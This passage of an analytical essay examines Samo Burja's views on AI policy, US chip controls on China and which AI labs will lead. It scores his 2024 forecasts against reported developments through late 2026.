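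The government acted quickly and tried something new, but the resulting system was not good. Officials completed the testing framework in August and refused to publish it. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* relays reports that the framework's key terms lack clear definitions, and that once a company has shared a model with the government, its own staff can no longer use that model. Companies might then run older and less safe versions internally. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still had to ask which models the framework covers and who may see it.

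Burja could take this as support for his doubts about government and alignment. It is much harder to reconcile with *Science Needs Sovereigns*, where he wants powerful individuals to be able to raise up new ideas "on a whim". The same discretion lets officials punish a company they dislike, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that they were doing so, because Anthropic had been feuding with the administration over military uses of its models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the intervention may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts. Both remedies are procedural, and Burja rarely writes favorably about procedures in his essays.

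### Do chip controls subsidise China?

Burja told Labenz that the 2022 American chip controls were "too little, too late". He thought they might have worked in 2010, but by the 2020s they amounted to a subsidy for Chinese manufacturers, who had to beat only the weakened chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell in China. China's technology companies are large enough to provide a market, and the government could also place orders.

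In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a large gap in the controls by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI labs, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this to become at least twelve months if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also reports delays at Z.AI and DeepSeek.

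So the chip controls hurt. Four years after they began, Chinese chipmakers had not replaced what Moonshot was renting abroad, which is evidence that the policy was not merely self-defeating. But part of the slowdown comes from OpenAI and Anthropic blocking distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters notes in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) that distillation could undercut the chip controls.

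Burja's claim was about chipmakers, though, and the same rule can harm a Chinese lab and help a Chinese chip company. A lab that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in another country has a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. Some signs of this kind of effect appeared in the summer. Transformer noted reports that the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating Chinese chipmaking tools as a hedge against American controls, although some observers thought they were posturing. It also cited a claim by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that China could close the compute gap in 24 to 36 months. So far, the short-term harm to the labs is much clearer than any long-term benefit to their suppliers. Measuring that benefit would require the Chinese chipmakers' sales figures and a good estimate of what they would have sold without the controls.

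### Readers in policy

Labenz is the most sympathetic of Burja's interviewers on these questions. He was glad to hear someone with a reputation for realpolitik argue for working constructively with China, and he agreed about building more power stations. He also disliked the chip controls, but for a different reason. He thought China could only read them as an attempt to hold it down or dominate it.

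He mainly doubted the AI DARPA. The name suggested secret research to him, and he worried that two countries working in secret would assume the worst about each other and take greater risks. Burja replied that the American government is bad at secret technology and should hand whatever it can to private companies, even if China catches up three or four years later.

Matt Clifford, the British co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, interviewed Burja in 2021 and called his Great Founder Theory manuscript one of the most interesting things he had read that year. Clifford later helped to organise the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit as the prime minister's representative, and wrote its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025. Clifford interviewed many thinkers, and his praise for the manuscript is not evidence that it shaped the plan.

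It is hard to find policy writers who use or criticise the term "live player". It would clearly have fit the events of June 2026, when a few officials improvised control over an industry, but the debate was mostly about licensing and executive power. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

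## Which AI labs Burja expects to matter

In the 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Burja said he would bet on the AI company with the best scientists, even if another company had raised more money and bought more compute. He presented this as a heresy at a time when much of the industry expected the companies with the largest training runs to win.

### Why he would bet on scientists

Burja started from how little anyone knew about why AI models work. When engineers built supersonic aircraft, he said, 80 or 90% of the science was already settled. AI developers had no such theory, so he called a large training run an experiment. The best AI scientists he could find to interview disagreed. He therefore distrusted scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, rested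 on physics that people understood. He thought an AI lab could hit a scientific barrier at any time, and that more compute might not overcome it.

Somebody would then have to find another method, and Burja doubts that software engineers or data scientists would do it. He wants people who care deeply about the subject and whom marketing and social pressure do not easily confuse. His examples are Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who wants to understand the nature of intelligence, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who talks about the models in an almost religious way. Scientists make progress by attacking the current approach, but businesses reward people for promoting it, so Burja expects commercial pressure to drive out the people a lab most needs.

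Burja thinks fear is a poor motive too. Some mathematicians took up AI because they were frightened by the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. Burja expects them to make very good engineers but average scientists.

Anthropic is an awkward case for this view because its founders started it in large part out of worry about dangerous AI. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among all models. Burja could reply that Anthropic is winning through good engineering, but that would mean good engineering is enough to win, at least for now, which would make the rule much less useful.

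The rule is also hard to apply from outside. Burja thought someone could list about 90% of the scientists likely to break the current paradigm, count how many work at each company, and check which company can leave them alone. But whoever compiled the list would have to recognise unorthodox talent before it had produced anything, and Burja explained in *Science Needs Sovereigns* why most people can't do this.

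### OpenAI before and after ChatGPT

Burja's model of a good lab is early OpenAI, which people used to mock for releasing white papers instead of products. In his account, Sam Altman and Elon Musk recruited the best researchers they could find and gave them something close to tenure. Then ChatGPT went viral, and the "dream team" split apart. If the product had flopped, he said, the team would still be together and AI theory would be further ahead. He thought the market underrated the scientists who had worked at OpenAI before it was widely seen as a success, and he advised other companies to poach them.

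The dates don't fit this story very well, because the research haven was already changing before its first famous product, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. Dario Amodei, whom Burja names as one of the key people, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic the next year. Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had also set up a profit-making arm, taken a billion dollars from Microsoft and started selling access to its models, largely because its research needed more computing power than donors would pay for.

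Sutskever's departure fits better. He took part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, left the following year, and founded Safe Superintelligence. According to The Decoder (2025), the company has raised $3 billion and plans to do research without releasing products. Burja had said that nobody could recreate the early OpenAI in the current environment. Investors were evidently willing to fund another attempt, but Sutskever declines to discuss his technical ideas, whereas the early OpenAI published its work.

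DeepMind is a useful comparison because it stayed inside a giant company. Hassabis made winning a Nobel Prize one of its business objectives, people familiar with the effort told bdnews24 (2025). He also turned down a joint venture with OpenAI around 2019 and gave little priority to a financial trading project that had included talks with BlackRock. He won his Nobel in 2024. But by June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a sense that science mattered less at Google DeepMind than it had just before ChatGPT. In a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) hosted that month, Hassabis said AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. Burja seems to have been right on this point, since competition pulled a curiosity-driven lab towards products even though its owner could easily have afforded to leave it alone.

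### Who can keep paying

Money still matters under Burja's rule. He expected most AI companies to fold within a few years, leaving the giants and the labs they support. He compared Google to Saudi Arabia, which can start building a giant skyscraper across the desert because it has money to spare. Google could build "pyramids of compute" and remain one of the most profitable companies in the world.

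In the interview, Labenz listed the leading American companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, followed by Meta and Musk's companies. Burja did not dispute the list and, when asked who else to watch, talked about India and Europe. Labenz's top three still led in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newly released Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't show whether scientists or compute matter more, since all three companies have plenty of both.

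Moonshot fits Burja's claim about giants. The Chinese lab raised $2 billion in May 2026, and its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, according to Gordon (2026). Its competitors MiniMax and Z.ai raised money another way, by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January. The largest American labs have become giants themselves. In Buying Into the Singularity's *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, a 2026 podcast interview with Burja, the host Nevin Freeman said OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth around $1 trillion each. Burja was probably right that small labs need a rich patron, but he did not foresee how quickly a few labs would become able to raise large sums on their own.

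### Applying the live-player test

Bismarck Brief returned to these questions in a series called "AI 2026". Its subjects include Hassabis, Sutskever and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as well as the French lab Mistral and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. Half of these subjects are individuals, which fits the firm's view that individuals steer institutions. A profile does not mean the firm considers its subject a live player, since a consultancy also has to cover companies its clients ask about.

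OpenAI easily passes Burja's test. It went from publishing white papers to making one of the most popular consumer products ever, and its models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It has kept doing new things after losing many of the people Burja thought essential. Either it trained good successors, which he considered likely, or the people who left mattered less than he thought.

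Google is harder to classify because the answer depends on which people in it one is judging. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still control a majority of its votes, so in Burja's terms Pichai's power is borrowed. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but OpenAI was the first to build a hit product on it. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to speed up its response to ChatGPT, according to the encyclopedia entry *Google DeepMind*. Burja expects an owned bureaucracy to reorganise in this way when it faces a serious challenge. But Google was responding to someone else's new idea, and copying a rival is a familiar script for large companies. DeepMind looks like a live player when judged by its protein research. Whether Google as a whole is one remains unclear, because Burja does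 not say how much of a company has to be capable of new things.

The test hardly works for Safe Superintelligence, because outsiders have to judge by behaviour, and the company releases no products and keeps its ideas secret. A small group around a scientist of Sutskever's standing probably meets both of Burja's conditions, tight coordination and a living tradition of knowledge. But the company's plan is not especially new, because OpenAI started in much the same way in 2015.

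Moonshot is better evidence for the scientists rule. Its founder is a US-trained academic, according to The Wire China (2025), and the lab has worked under American chip controls for most of its existence. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding and cost much less to use, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The chip shortage may have helped by forcing Chinese labs to get more out of weaker hardware, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). Burja had made a similar point about Soviet mathematicians, who worked out efficient methods on paper because they lacked good computers. Kimi K3 shows that Moonshot can catch up quickly. It is less certain that the lab is a live player, since others had already reached the goal it was pursuing, and Chinese labs have also learned from the outputs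 of American models.

Burja was pessimistic about Europe in 2024, which matters for Mistral. His reason was that Emmanuel Macron, a champion of AI, had "stepped down". Macron had not stepped down, and was still president in November 2026. Burja may have meant the parliamentary elections of summer 2024, in which Macron lost ground.

### The forecasts two years later

Burja asked Labenz why AI agents, which are models running in a loop to pursue a goal, "melt down into incoherence" and fail to act on the world. This was a fair description in 2024 but is now wrong. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, using a research system that found the proof on the third day of its run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Many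 experts were slower to change their minds than the evidence warranted. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) introduces the sharp change of opinion with the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who was still calling agents slop in October 2025. The episode also has a segment on why AI still struggles to run a business, so Burja's complaint still has some merit outside software and mathematics.

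Burja said that AI was not yet useful for "novel social science research", because it usually gave him the consensus in a field and his work consists of finding where the consensus is wrong. In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems have moved far beyond the consensus. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so the systems were doing more than searching for exceptions. When OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that it contained a completely new construction.

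Social scientists, however, have no proof checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, which is close to Burja's complaint. But two of them analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, and many consultancies pay for work of that standard. Burja's "not useful" is therefore out of date even in his own line of work, though he could still defend "not original".

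Burja said in 2024 that more compute was no longer bringing huge improvements and that labs were instead finding cheaper ways to get the results they already had. He was right about the cheaper methods, as Kimi K3's price suggests, but wrong about compute. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and Fable 5.2 beat that trend in November 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also scored above the lab's own trend, which the lab credited to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

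Some of this progress came from new ideas. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and other labs soon adopted the method. Burja could fairly call that science. But the method also needed a great deal of compute, so it did little to weaken the companies that had bought the most.

The current approach may still stop producing progress. Sutskever argued in November 2025 that scaling no longer guaranteed progress, then clarified within days that it would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, though something important would still be missing. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman as saying he would bet on another architecture as big an advance as the transformer was. Hassabis told CMSWire that AI might need something beyond existing methods to discover new knowledge,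 and that his team was working very hard on getting models to keep learning after training. Burja's expectation of new paradigms is therefore respectable inside the leading labs, but his supporting example was weak. He said that diffusion models generated images and transformers did not, but diffusion is a way of producing an image step by step, and several leading systems already used a transformer to carry out those steps.

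Burja offered to bet anyone that superintelligence "in this AGI sense" was not five years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks, whereas superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them, so a serious bet would have needed clearer terms. On either reading, the bet stays open until the second half of 2029. Burja may well win. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. But Burja mentioned 20 or 200 years as the alternatives, and few people who have followed AI over the past year would now choose 200.

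He also made several smaller forecasts, most of which nobody can score yet.

| Burja's forecast in 2024 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most AI companies will fold within a few years | Open, and hard to score because many sell their staff and technology to a larger company instead of closing |
| A formidable Indian software giant will emerge in perhaps five to ten years | Open until 2029 at the earliest |
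| New architectures will generate text better than transformers do | Open, with no deadline |
| AI working only as it did in 2024 cannot bring economic growth of 5 or 6% a year | Impossible to score, because the technology has changed |

### Scientists on the move

Testing the rule properly would require labs with excellent scientists and little compute, or much compute and few excellent scientists. Such labs are rare because scientists like to work where they can run large experiments, and investors fund companies that employ famous scientists. Meta came closest to the second case in 2025, when it had enormous computing power but its Llama 4 models disappointed. It responded by offering researchers some of the largest pay packages in the industry's history, so its managers seem to have agreed with Burja that it lacked excellent scientists. The hiring did not quickly solve the problem, since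 Meta was still outside the top three of the Artificial Analysis ranking more than a year later.

Google provides evidence against the rule. In June 2026 Fortune reported that the departures of Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hassabis, were raising doubts about whether Google could win the AI race. Someone following Burja's rule would then have lowered their estimate of Google's chances. Four months later Google had its best result of the year when Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Gemini 4 Argon, took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

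That test is a little unfair, because departing scientists leave behind their ideas and the colleagues they trained, and the damage might not appear until 2027. Google's explanation of the earlier Argon model's score is a bigger problem for Burja's argument. If compute and better organisation lifted that model above the lab's trend, then a company can speed up without a new paradigm. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, has since named a third cause, saying that AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in recent gains. As that help grows, it will become harder to tell how much of a lab's progress comes from its human scientists.

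Moonshot is the closest case to a controlled comparison, because its scientists will be the same people next year, but it expects much slower releases if it loses its overseas computing. The lab reached the frontier on limited hardware through skill, but it can't keep up the pace without chips. A more accurate version of Burja's rule might be that a lab needs good scientists to compete at all, and that compute explains much of the difference in how well the labs that have them do.

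Burja's emphasis has moved in this direction. In 2024 he called generative AI as much of a buzzword as "web3", the term for internet services built on cryptocurrency, and said that the industry overvalued compute. By June 2026, in *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI* (Jaffee and Burja, 2026), he described AI as a demand shock that would spread through energy, manufacturing and construction. In Buying Into the Singularity, he said that a real AI revolution was probably beginning, and discussed Dutch chipmaking equipment and natural gas as investments. He had already recommended more power stations and chip factories in 2024, so this is more a shift in emphasis than a reversal.

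He also told Freeman there was about a 30% chance that the present civilisation would reach the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes explosive. In the other 70% of cases, he imagined people thousands of years from now marvelling that early twenty-first-century North America had been building data centres, and that five times as many might have given it a superintelligence. He was joking, but in 2024 he would have said that what was missing was theorists, rather than data centres. He put no date on the 30%, so we can't tell from it whether he would still offer the five-year bet.
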